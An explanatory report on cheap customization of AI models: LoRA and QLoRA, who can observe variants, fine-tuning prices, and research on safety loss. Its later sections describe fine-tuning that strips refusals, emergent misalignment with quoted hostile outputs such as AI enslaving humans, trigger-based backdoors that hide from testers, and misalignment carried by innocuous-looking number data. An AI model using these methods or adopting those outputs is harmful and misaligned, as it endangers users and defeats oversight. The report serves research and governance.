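# Cheap customization of AI models and the tracking of downstream deployments

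## What a model variant is and who can see it

A model variant is a customized version of an existing AI model. A bank that wants a chatbot for its website can adapt a general model, such as Anthropic's Claude or Alibaba's Qwen, instead of training one from scratch. It can give the model a page of instructions, a folder of documents or some extra training on the bank's own examples. The result may answer quite differently from the original. The company that trained the original and regulators may never learn that the bank's version exists.

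A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. Training adjusts these numbers until the responses are good. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares them to knobs and dials in a machine. The base model is the model that customization starts from, even if its developer has already trained it to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

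Who can change a model's weights depends on who holds them. Developers of hosted models keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests through an interface (an API). Developers of open-weight models publish the weights. Microsoft (2026), in a letter defending this practice, wrote that anyone can then download, inspect and modify the model and run it on their own infrastructure. Open-weight models are not necessarily open source. Young (2026) explains in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* that the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires the training data, and that without it, a person who downloads the weights may have little idea what went into them.

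### Ways of making a variant

The lightest way to customize a model is prompting. A deployer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before every conversation, without changing the model's weights. Adding documents works much the same way. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* describes a hosted service in which the software retrieves relevant passages from the customer's files and inserts them into the prompt. A deployer can also connect tools that let the model search the web, run code or act in other programs.

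Most businesses seem to use these simpler methods rather than retraining. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) and found that 14 ran on off-the-shelf models with unchanged weights. Five used fine-tuning, and four of those five combined the tuned model with off-the-shelf ones. The sample is small, but if the pattern holds more widely, the typical variant leaves no new model file to register.

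Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples, which changes its weights. A cheaper form trains only an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the software loads alongside the base model. The most common kind is a LoRA adapter, which *Fine-Tuning Simplified* describes as two small matrices that modify the model's weights when it runs. Suppose one block of weights is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or nearly 17 million. Training leaves that table unchanged and produces two smaller ones, say 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. The software multiplies these to get a full-sized table of corrections, which it adds to the original. The two smaller tables hold about 131,000 numbers in total, less than 1% of the number in the block.

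Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them, for example 60% of one and 40% of the other. It needs no training data. According to *Model Merging* (2026), people can do it on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor, and merges made up roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM leaderboard of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models.

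Quantization stores a model's weights with less precision, for instance in 4 bits per number instead of 16. This shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size and lets the model run on cheaper machines, but the rounding can change its answers slightly.

Engineers usually use "derivative" to mean a variant with its own weights, made from another model's weights. The chain of models behind a derivative is its lineage. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which traced influence among models on Hugging Face, used a rule that fits this meaning. Its annotators were told to count a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and then trains, quantizes or merges them, but not if it only shares architecture or code. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, is awkward to record because the new model can pick up much of the old one's behavior without inheriting any of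 its weights. Under the paper's rule, a model trained from scratch on another's outputs has no parent.

### Why people customize

Most of the reasons for adapting a model are ordinary. A general model is rarely the best available tool for a particular job in a particular language, and its developer is unlikely to make it so. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that the companies training large models lack both the capacity and the sector knowledge to adapt them to every use. In an older example, OpenAI worked with the Korean operator SK Telecom to fine-tune GPT-4 on telecom conversations in Korean. By OpenAI's account, the quality of conversation summaries rose 35%, and satisfaction scores rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5.

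Cost is another reason. The job site Indeed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to write explanations of job recommendations. Because the tuned model needed far less instruction, Indeed shortened its prompts by 80% and went from under a million messages a month to about 20 million, according to OpenAI. In *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, Maor (2026) lists lower costs, data privacy and greater control as the reasons organizations adopt open-weight models, but warns that many neglect the risks.

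User privacy conflicts with tracking. In its report on open weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration counts among their benefits that people can use a model without sharing data with third parties. A hospital might choose a local model for that reason. But keeping patient records away from the developer also keeps the developer from noticing if the hospital's variant starts giving bad advice. Any scheme for tracking variants has to account for users who have good reasons not to be monitored.

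### The parties in the chain

Meta, which trains the open-weight Llama models, is the upstream developer of a medical assistant built on one of them. A team that fine-tunes the model for medicine is the downstream modifier. A sharing platform then offers the fine-tuned model's files for download, or a hosting platform runs the model on its own machines and returns its answers. A clinic that builds the model into an assistant for its patients is the deployer, and the patients are the end users.

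The first few links in this chain are real. In *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang include Meditron, a version of Llama for the medical domain, as an example in a map of the field. They drew up the map for the nonprofit Partnership on AI after a 2024 workshop with the code-sharing site GitHub. They caution that some steps happen in parallel or repeat, some never happen, and one organization often fills several roles. OpenAI, for instance, trains models, hosts them and runs a store for customized versions. When a single company does everything, responsibility is easier to assign, but outsiders see less of what goes on.

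Downstream modifiers are the hardest group to define. Williams and colleagues use the term "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies a model that someone else developed, whether by changing its weights or by building software around it. The term covers hobbyists, academics, start-ups and multinationals, along with some people who mean harm. Laws define the group more narrowly. The group can also grow quickly. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organizations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. A modifier may know little about how the base model was developed, and can damage its safeguards without realizing it. The upstream developer also can't foresee everything that people will do to its model.

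### Who can observe what

How much anyone can see of a customization depends mainly on whose computers do the work. The table shows which parties other than the customer can normally observe each part. A dash means that no outside party can, including the upstream developer.

| Way of customizing | Instructions | Training data | Resulting weights | Live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a hosted model | The host, often the upstream developer | There is none | Unchanged base model | The host, within the limits of the contract |
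| Fine-tuning through the provider's service | The provider | The provider | The provider; the customer gets no copy | The provider, within the limits of the contract |
| Fine-tuning an open-weight model on a rented service | The rented service, if it also hosts the variant | The rented service | The rented service; the customer can download a copy | The rented service, until the customer runs the variant elsewhere |
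| Fine-tuning an open-weight model on one's own machine | — | — | — | — |

A developer that runs a variant on its own servers does not necessarily review what the variant tells people, and may lack the permission or the records to do so. OpenAI's documentation on customer data states that the company logs prompts and responses by default for up to 30 days to detect abuse, though approved customers can opt out. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the company keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request and its staff cannot review them, with an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse. Automated checks still run on each interaction.

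The host may also be a different company from the developer. Amazon's Bedrock service offers Anthropic's Claude models, and a change of terms has already ended Anthropic's access to some of the traffic. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers using Claude Fable 5 had to let Bedrock send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would hold them for 30 days with human review. According to AWS's *Data retention* page, Amazon now keeps the material for up to 30 days and may review it, because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access, but Anthropic receives none of it.

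An upstream developer sees the most when customers fine-tune through its own service. OpenAI keeps fine-tuning files and jobs until the customer deletes them, and its zero-retention option does not cover them. The customer never receives the weights. According to *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), from Stanford's guide for researchers, RCpedia, the customer can use the tuned model only through the API.

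OpenAI is closing this route, however. In May 2026 it stopped offering self-serve fine-tuning to organizations that hadn't used it before, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027, according to OpenAI's retirement schedule. Tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Microsoft has been more accommodating, letting its current customers continue to train versions of two older OpenAI models, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, February 2026). Some OpenAI customers will presumably make do with prompting, but OpenAI will lose sight of those who switch to open-weight models.

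Rented fine-tuning services add a third party between the model's developer and the customer. Thinking Machines, for example, runs its service Tinker on its own clusters, so the customer's training data passes through its machines. Together AI offers a similar service, and its guide *Deploy a fine-tuned model* describes how customers can host the finished model there or download it. After a download, the company knows that it helped make a variant and what went into it, but can't see how the variant is used. The upstream developer, such as Alibaba for a tuned Qwen, sees none of this unless it also runs the service.

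Outsiders cannot observe a variant that runs on the customer's own machine. NTIA notes that developers who release weights give up both control over what end users do and visibility into it, and cannot withdraw access later. In January 2026, Vicens reported in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* that thousands of servers were running open models outside the security controls of the big platforms, and that researchers had found hundreds of instances with their guardrails removed. If a modifier chooses to publish the modified model, anyone can inspect its weights, but the training data and live use stay hidden.

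### Knowing that a variant exists and knowing how it behaves

People who talk about "tracking" models tend to conflate two problems: finding out that a variant exists and where it came from, and finding out what it does when someone uses it. A good record can completely solve the first problem without helping with the second.

On Hugging Face, tracing where a model came from can be easier than telling whether it breaks the rules. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analyzed 1.86 million models there and drew family trees connecting fine-tuned models to their parents. Yet the platform can struggle to identify models that break its own content rules, even though it holds their files, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). That paper treats identifying a model as a question for provenance methods and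 lists evaluating thousands of models as a separate unsolved problem, since new uploads arrive daily, architectures differ, and thorough tests are expensive.

A variant does not reliably keep its parent's properties, so testing the parent is not enough. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) studied how fine-tuning affects models trained to meet a fairness standard. A downstream developer could undo the fairness, though doing so compromised other goals. The upstream training constrained some later choices but did not guarantee that the variant would be fair.

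Even a model's exact weights don't show how it will behave in an app, because behavior also depends on the system prompt. *Augur* (2026), which describes a tool for rehearsing how people might react to product and policy changes, reports a test of three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 on the same 11 cases under two prompts. With the finished app's prompt, the models got between six and eight cases right. With a generic prompt, they proposed actions that were not among the five allowed, and accuracy fell sharply. One of the fine-tuned versions was the best of the three under the app's prompt and the worst under the generic one. With only 11 cases the exact scores mean little, and much of the drop came from answers in the wrong format rather than poor judgment. But an inspector who tested the right weights with the wrong system prompt would have misjudged what the app's users were getting.

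Conversely, a tester or an attentive customer may learn a great deal about how a chatbot behaves without knowing which model is behind it. That matters when someone finds a flaw in a base model. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after an April 2025 update turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. The developer of such a model can at best warn whoever runs a copy or a derivative, and to do that it needs to know who they are.

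## What it costs to customize a model

Developers lose track of derivatives of their models partly because making one costs so little. OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and by its own count thousands of organizations have since trained hundreds of thousands of models. By July 2026, further training a small open-weight model on 50 million tokens (words or fragments of words) cost about $22. Much of the saving comes from LoRA and QLoRA, two techniques that reduce the memory needed for training.

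### How LoRA works

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. The graphics processors (GPUs) must hold the weights, a correction for each one and, with the usual training method, a running record of past corrections. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) puts the total for GPT-3's 175 billion weights at 1.2 terabytes, which would fill fifteen of the 80-gigabyte GPUs that companies now rent out by the hour.

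Hu and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, suspected that the changes a model needs for a new task are much simpler than the model itself. Call the 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights from the earlier example W. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves W as it is and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A:

new weights = W + BA

At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is a table of corrections as large as W, so every weight can change. But training adjusts only the 65,536 numbers in B and A, 0.39% as many as the 16,777,216 in W. As a result, it can't set each correction independently, because every row of the table must be a weighted sum of the eight rows in A.

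Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. Their product is then zero, and the model behaves exactly like the base model. The software runs an example through the model, compares the model's predictions with the answer in the example, and nudges A and B so that the right answer becomes slightly more likely. W never changes. After some number of passes over the examples, A and B are the whole result. (The software also multiplies BA by a constant that sets how strongly the correction applies.)

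The suspicion was right, at least for the tasks Hu and colleagues tried. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough in tables whose full rank was 12,288. On GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, a version of the RoBERTa model averaged 89.0 after LoRA training of 0.8 million numbers and 88.9 after ordinary fine-tuning of all 355 million. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) cites research from Thinking Machines, which found that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning if the adapter covers all the model's layers and is large enough for the information in the dataset. Continued training on a very large body of new text does not meet those conditions.

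For GPT-3, LoRA cut the memory needed for training to 350 gigabytes. It saved much less arithmetic, because every example still has to pass through the whole model. Each GPU processed 43.1 tokens a second with LoRA, up from 32.5 without it. The saving in arithmetic is the relevant one where a law measures modifications by their training compute.

The finished GPT-3 adapter, with rank 4 and corrections to only some of the tables, took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a full copy of the model. A company could store the base model and 100 such adapters in about 354 gigabytes, while 100 full copies would take 35 terabytes. Small adapters also save money for training services. Thinking Machines uses LoRA in its Tinker service so that many customers' training runs can share the same pool of machines.

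An adapter is also easy to move. After a job on Together AI, a customer can copy the adapter to a local cluster and load it into software such as Ollama, according to RCpedia. The customer can instead add BA to W permanently, which produces an ordinary full-size model file with no separate adapter to notice.

### Training on compressed weights

With LoRA, most of the remaining memory goes to the frozen weights. *QLoRA* (2023) introduced a way to shrink those too. The method rounds the base model's weights to 4 bits each, keeps them fixed, and trains a 16-bit adapter on top. A model with 65 billion weights takes up 130 gigabytes at 16 bits and 32.5 at 4 bits, which leaves room to train an adapter for it on a single 48-gigabyte GPU. A model with 33 billion weights fits on a 24-gigabyte GPU, a size available in gaming cards.

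Four bits allow only 16 possible values per weight. QLoRA spaces them unevenly, with more of them near zero, because most weights lie there. The software also stores scaling factors that convert the 16 values back to the original range. QLoRA compresses these factors too, which saves about 0.37 bits per weight, according to *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* (2026), or about 3 gigabytes on the 65-billion-weight model. If a long example would overflow the GPU's memory, the software moves part of the training record to the computer's main memory.

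Despite the rounding, models tuned with QLoRA did as well on language benchmarks in the original tests as models tuned at 16 bits. Researchers still use the method. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) describes training a general language model to label proteins by function. Anyone with a suitable GPU can make a derivative at home for little more than the cost of electricity, without sending the job to an outside company.

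### How much data it takes

OpenAI's fine-tuning guide sets a minimum of 10 examples. OpenAI reports improvements with 50 to 100, though the right number varies greatly with the task. It recommends starting with 50 well-made examples and, if those have no effect, rethinking the task or the prompt before adding more.

The guide includes a sample job that trains GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, to look up the weather when asked. The training file has ten examples, each for a different American city. The service goes over them ten times, processes 1,700 tokens in all and finishes in about 15 minutes. At OpenAI's price of $1.50 per million tokens for that model, the job costs about a quarter of a cent.

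Teaching a model something harder takes more data, but often not much more money. Huynh mentions a published tutorial that trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, with four passes over 7,244 examples. The training took about three hours and $25, including failed runs.

### Prices from 2023 to 2026

The best-known price comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which used ten harmful examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with requests it had been trained to refuse. The same team's policy brief, Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), puts the cost at under $0.20. At OpenAI's listed price of $8 per million tokens for the model, 20 cents buys 25,000 tokens of training. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but training Qwen3-8B on 25,000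 tokens costs about one cent on Tinker.

Some of OpenAI's later models cost less to customize than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and others cost more. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed training at $3 per million tokens for GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, and $1.50 for GPT-4.1 nano, from 2025. Training the larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cost $25 per million tokens, about three times as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Services that tune open-weight models are mostly cheaper. The table shows what the same two jobs cost on several of them. The small job makes four passes over 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each, for a total of 2 million tokens. The large job processes 50 million. The Tinker and rented-GPU rates come from Huynh, who writes for Beam, a GPU rental company that competes with Tinker. The Together AI rate comes from *All Together AI Fine-tuning Plans & Pricing*, by the price-comparison site Costbench, and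 the usual $4 minimum charge comes from Together AI's *Pricing*. The cloud company Spheron reported Fireworks AI's July rate, and Fireworks AI published the November rates.

| Model and service | Date of price | Per million tokens | Small job | Large job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, OpenAI | Sept. 2026 | $25.00 | $50.00 | $1,250 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, OpenAI | Sept. 2026 | $5.00 | $10.00 | $250 |
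| Qwen3-8B, Tinker | July 2026 | $0.44 | $0.88 | $22 |
| Models up to 16 billion weights, Together AI | May 2026 | $0.48 | $4.00 (minimum) | $24 |
| Models up to 16 billion weights, Fireworks AI | July 2026 | $0.50 | $1.00 | $25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tinker | July 2026 | $1.18 | $2.35 | $59 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Fireworks AI | Nov. 2026 | $2.14 | $4.28 | $107 |
| Kimi K3, Fireworks AI | Nov. 2026 | $32.55 | $65.10 | $1,628 |
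| A model with 8 billion weights, rented GPU | July 2026 | about $0.09 | about $0.20 | about $5 |

The totals are approximate, because models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. For a small model, the three services charge almost the same, apart from Together AI's minimum charge. Renting a GPU directly looks cheapest, but the customer also pays for idle time. Huynh estimates that renting is cheaper once the GPU is busy more than 40 to 50% of the time.

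A model's size is a poor guide to the cost of tuning it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for any one token, a design called mixture of experts. According to Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup*, the cost of tuning such models depends on the weights in use, not the total. On Tinker, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B costs less than a third as much to train as Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model that uses all its weights for every token.

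Prices didn't keep falling in 2026. In July, Tinker raised most of its training rates by about 10% and its rates for generating text by about 50%, citing the cost of computing. Fireworks AI charged $6 an hour for an H100, a widely used GPU, until the end of April, according to Costbench, and $8 by November. Even so, a small job still costs very little. A company's finance department would not notice a $4 charge, and a regulator looking for customized models could learn little from spending.

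### Prompting and fine-tuning compared

Writing a system prompt takes time but costs nothing. The deployer pays for it with each request, because the model has to process the instructions again. At OpenAI's price of $0.40 per million input tokens for GPT-4.1 mini, a 2,000-token prompt adds less than a tenth of a cent to each request. A company could write a hundred prompts and pay only for the ones people use.

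Fine-tuning can save money at high volume by making long instructions unnecessary, as it did for Indeed. But OpenAI charges twice as much per token to run a tuned GPT-4.1 mini as the ordinary one. For a million requests, each with a 200-token question and a 200-token answer, the ordinary model costs $1,200 with 2,000 tokens of instructions, and the tuned model costs $800 without them. However, OpenAI gives a 75% discount on GPT-4.1 mini input that it has recently processed and stored. If the instructions always qualify, the ordinary model costs $600, which is less than the tuned model even before the cost of training is included.

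OpenAI gave a similar reason for winding down its fine-tuning service. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email to developers in which the company described GPT-5.5 and other recent models as "much better at following instructions and formats" than their predecessors. OpenAI added that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" and that it was seeing fewer uses that require fine-tuning.

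This is plausible, but OpenAI had also made fine-tuning less attractive. The newest models on its fine-tuning price list date from April 2025, so customers had to choose between tuning an old model and prompting a much better one. That may explain some of the fall in demand. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer guessed, without evidence, that the company was short of GPUs. Another complained that prices for new models had jumped. They have for the flagships, from $1.25 per million input tokens for GPT-5 to $10 for GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI also sells GPT-5.6 Luna, a small recent model, at $0.20, so prompting can still be very cheap.

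Sawers notes that Google still offers managed fine-tuning of Gemini through Vertex AI, as Amazon does for Claude through Bedrock, and that the methods for open-weight models are unaffected. Sawers also quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools, who says that a few specialist companies, such as the makers of coding assistants, train models more than ever, while most others now work on the prompts, tools and tests around a model. If Voss is right, most new variants will be prompts, and derivative models will come from a smaller and more committed group.

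### What is still expensive

Good training data can cost far more than the training. Someone has to collect or write the examples, check them and remove the bad ones. Costbench's *OpenAI Fine-tuning vs Together AI Fine-tuning Pricing* estimates this labor at $3,000 to $8,000 for a Together AI project, although the estimate is based on a single source. Distillation can reduce this cost. OpenAI's guide suggests prompting a large model until its answers are good enough, saving them, and training a smaller model on them. This works when a larger model can already do the task, but is less help to a hospital that wants to teach a model something no existing model knows.

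Reinforcement learning is also expensive. The model tries each problem many times instead of copying written answers, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The customer pays both to generate the attempts and to train on them. A run with 1,000 problems, 16 attempts at each and 5,000 tokens per attempt would produce 80 million tokens. At Fireworks AI's November prices, generating them with Kimi K3 and training on them once would cost about $4,800, before any charge for grading. Training the same model once on 1,000 written answers of 500 tokens would cost $16. OpenAI charged $100 an hour for reinforcement learning on its o4-mini model.

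People no longer need to own a large computer to tune a very large model. According to Thinking Machines, users of Tinker can tune models with a trillion weights or more by writing a short program that runs on an ordinary machine. Running a tuned model of this size is still expensive. Inkling, the company's own open-weight model, has 975 billion weights and uses about 41 billion at a time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026). The machine running it still has to hold all the weights in memory. Even at 4 bits each, they take up about 488 gigabytes, which requires at least four H200 GPUs with 141 gigabytes each. Fireworks AI charges $8 an hour per GPU, so four cost about $23,000 a month.

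Small models are easier to run, but hosting one can still cost more than customizing it. Running a single H100 continuously at the same rate costs nearly $5,800 a month, hundreds of times the cost of a $22 training job. Fireworks AI shuts down idle machines after an hour by default, but Together AI keeps charging for a dedicated machine until the customer stops it, according to its *Fine-Tuning Pricing* (2025). A hobbyist with a suitable GPU at home doesn't have to pay for hosting.

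Testing adds to the cost. OpenAI tells customers to set up tests before they spend anything on fine-tuning, and to hold back some of their examples so they can compare the tuned model with the original. Generating answers to a few thousand test questions costs a dollar or two on a small model. Deciding what to ask and judging the answers costs more, especially if the tests are meant to catch problems unrelated to the variant's purpose. LoRA does not reduce that work, so a modifier who makes ten variants in an afternoon still has to test all ten.

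## How customization changes behavior beyond its purpose

Before releasing a model, developers usually test whether it refuses dangerous or abusive requests. Fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when the training data has nothing to do with them. It can also introduce faults that the base model didn't have, on subjects that the people fine-tuning it never considered.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

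*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, a 2023 paper by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, describes the experiment that broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for under 20 cents using harmful examples. Another result in the paper is more worrying for an ordinary business. Qi and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct as well, which teaches a model to discuss images. Each run made a single pass over the data.

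Before and after training, the researchers gave the models 330 requests that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, 30 in each of 11 categories. GPT-4 rated the answers for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that got the worst rating.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
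| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

In the first row, the number of worst-rated answers rose from about 18 to 105. The starting figures for the same model differ because each dataset has its own system prompt.

The damage was uneven, with the models complying more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other kinds. A modifier who spot-checked a different category could therefore have missed most of the problem. Qi and colleagues suggested that learning new material may erase some of a model's safety training, or that training it to be helpful may work against training it to refuse. Mixing 250 refusals into the Alpaca data lowered the share of worst-rated answers from 31.8% to 21.8%, but with 1,000 refusals it was still 22.1%, four times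 as high as before fine-tuning.

### Same recipe, different results

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 are long out of date. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) examines whether repeating the same fine-tuning job and safety test on newer open-weight models produces the same score.

The team, at the National Research Council Canada, used Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, two small models that people can tune on consumer hardware. It trained each model separately on Dolly and on part of Alpaca, using 14,624 examples from each dataset after removing anything related to safety. It used the cheap method described earlier, a LoRA adapter on top of 4-bit weights. Each run made five passes over the data, and the researchers saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each pass. They repeated each run with five different random seeds,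 the numbers that fix the chance elements of training, and changed nothing else. The two models, two datasets, five seeds and five passes produced 100 checkpoints, and a control experiment supplied the other 50.

The safety test, SORRY-Bench, consists of 440 requests that a safe model should refuse, ranging from insults to terrorism. Another language model judged whether each answer gave substantial help. The score is the fraction of requests fulfilled, so a higher score is worse.

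Fine-tuning raised the score substantially in every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. After four passes over Dolly, two Llama variants that differed only in their seed scored 0.73 and 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. If a customer had required a score below 0.8, only the first would have passed.

More passes either raised the score further or left it unchanged. Earlier papers disagreed on this point, and Qi and colleagues saw a small drop in harmful answers between one and five passes.

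Temperature, a setting that controls how much chance goes into each word a model picks, also mattered. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word. The Llama variants fulfilled more harmful requests on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one variant might have concluded the opposite. For Mistral, temperature made no clear difference. A single checkpoint also got different scores when the team repeated the test at 0.7, and the spread was generally wider for fine-tuned models than for base models. When a user asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, one Llama variant scolded the user on one try and wrote the abuse on another.

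The control experiment tested whether the damage came from the data or from the mechanics of training. Fraser and colleagues had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself, then trained it on those answers. The harmfulness scores were much lower than with the original answers. After one pass over the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer than before. The researchers concluded that the new content or format causes most of the damage, and that compressing the weights and adding an adapter causes little.

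The paper calls both models instruction-tuned, but it links to the plain versions, which have had no such training. If the team tested those versions, part of the increase may instead come from the models learning to do what people ask, including harmful things. The control experiment also fits this explanation, since a model can't learn much about following instructions from its own poor attempts. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) saw a related pattern in another pair of Mistral models. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the plain version scored 0.31 before any tampering and the instruction-tuned version scored 0.64, probably because the plain version was bad at following instructions. The 2023 results don't have this problem, because both of those models had already had safety training.

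A fulfilled request doesn't always mean a harmful answer. When a user asked for political insults to use at a family dinner, a Mistral variant supplied them. One Llama variant instead made a harmless remark about the economy, and the judge still counted the request as fulfilled.

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was an exception. After fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, it fulfilled fewer harmful requests than before. Fraser and colleagues think OpenAI had added safeguards, and the service's log did show a safety evaluation. People who tune open-weight models on their own machines don't get such safeguards.

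### Emergent misalignment

Weak refusals mostly matter when someone asks for something harmful. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuned models could also give harmful answers to people who had not asked for anything harmful. Betley, Warncke and colleagues published a fuller account in Nature in 2026, titled *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

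The training dataset contained 6,000 programming tasks, and every answer had a security flaw with no comment or warning. For example, when the user asked for a function that copies a file, the assistant in the data wrote one that also let every user of the computer change the copy. After training on this dataset, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks, as the team expected.

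The researchers then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways neither the developer nor the user wanted. These included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion of contract killing to someone tired of their husband. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

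They compared these models with three others:

- One trained on secure code in much the same way.
- One trained on the same insecure code, but with users who had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class.
- One trained to comply with harmful requests.

None of them became misaligned in the same way. The second comparison is the most revealing, because the code was identical and only the reason for writing it had changed. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the answers affects what the model learns. A malicious assistant would give people faulty code without telling them, and training on such answers seems to make the model more like a malicious assistant in general.

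Refusal tests such as SORRY-Bench could miss the misalignment in the insecure-code models, because these models typically still refused openly harmful requests. The team also trained models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would see nothing unusual.

The format of a question can also hide the problem. In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. They collected 14,927 of these, removed the instruction to be evil, and trained new copies of GPT-4o on the numbers alone. Those copies also gave misaligned answers, most often to questions phrased like the training examples. Training on number sequences from an ordinary GPT-4o had almost no such effect. The insecure-code models, including some that had seemed fine when asked plain questions,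 gave more misaligned answers when asked to reply in the form of Python code.

Those number sequences often contained 666 or 911, which a careful reviewer might have noticed. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a stricter version of the experiment. A GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code generated the numbers, and the researchers discarded every sequence that contained any of 34 numbers with bad associations. Training on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment, even though they would have looked like ordinary numbers to anyone who inspected the file.

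### When it happens and when it doesn't

Other teams soon reproduced emergent misalignment with different training data. The datasets Betley and colleagues list, which contain bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports, led to misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appears in models from several developers, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, even when they are trained with the smallest possible LoRA adapter. Larger models generally show it more, though Google's Gemma family is an exception. A model with no safety training also showed it, so it is not just a side effect of that training.

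Occasional errors in the training data seem much less dangerous. A company whose support transcripts contain a few wrong answers is probably not creating a malicious chatbot. One study that Betley and colleagues review found that the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. A little further training on good examples reduced the effect, even when those examples came from another field.

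Nearly all of this research used data that a language model had at least partly written. When one team trained models on incorrect answers written by people, the models became broadly misaligned but also tended to become incoherent, which a customer would notice. It is still unclear how often training on real businesses' messy data produces a model that is both fluent and misaligned. Betley and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

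A modifier can't easily avoid broader misalignment by stopping training early or changing the learning schedule. In runs with a Qwen model, the misalignment emerged after the tendency to write insecure code, but while the model was still getting better at its task. Stopping before the misalignment appeared would have left the model only partly trained. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried various learning schedules and found none that clearly produced a better-behaved model that had learned the narrow task equally well.

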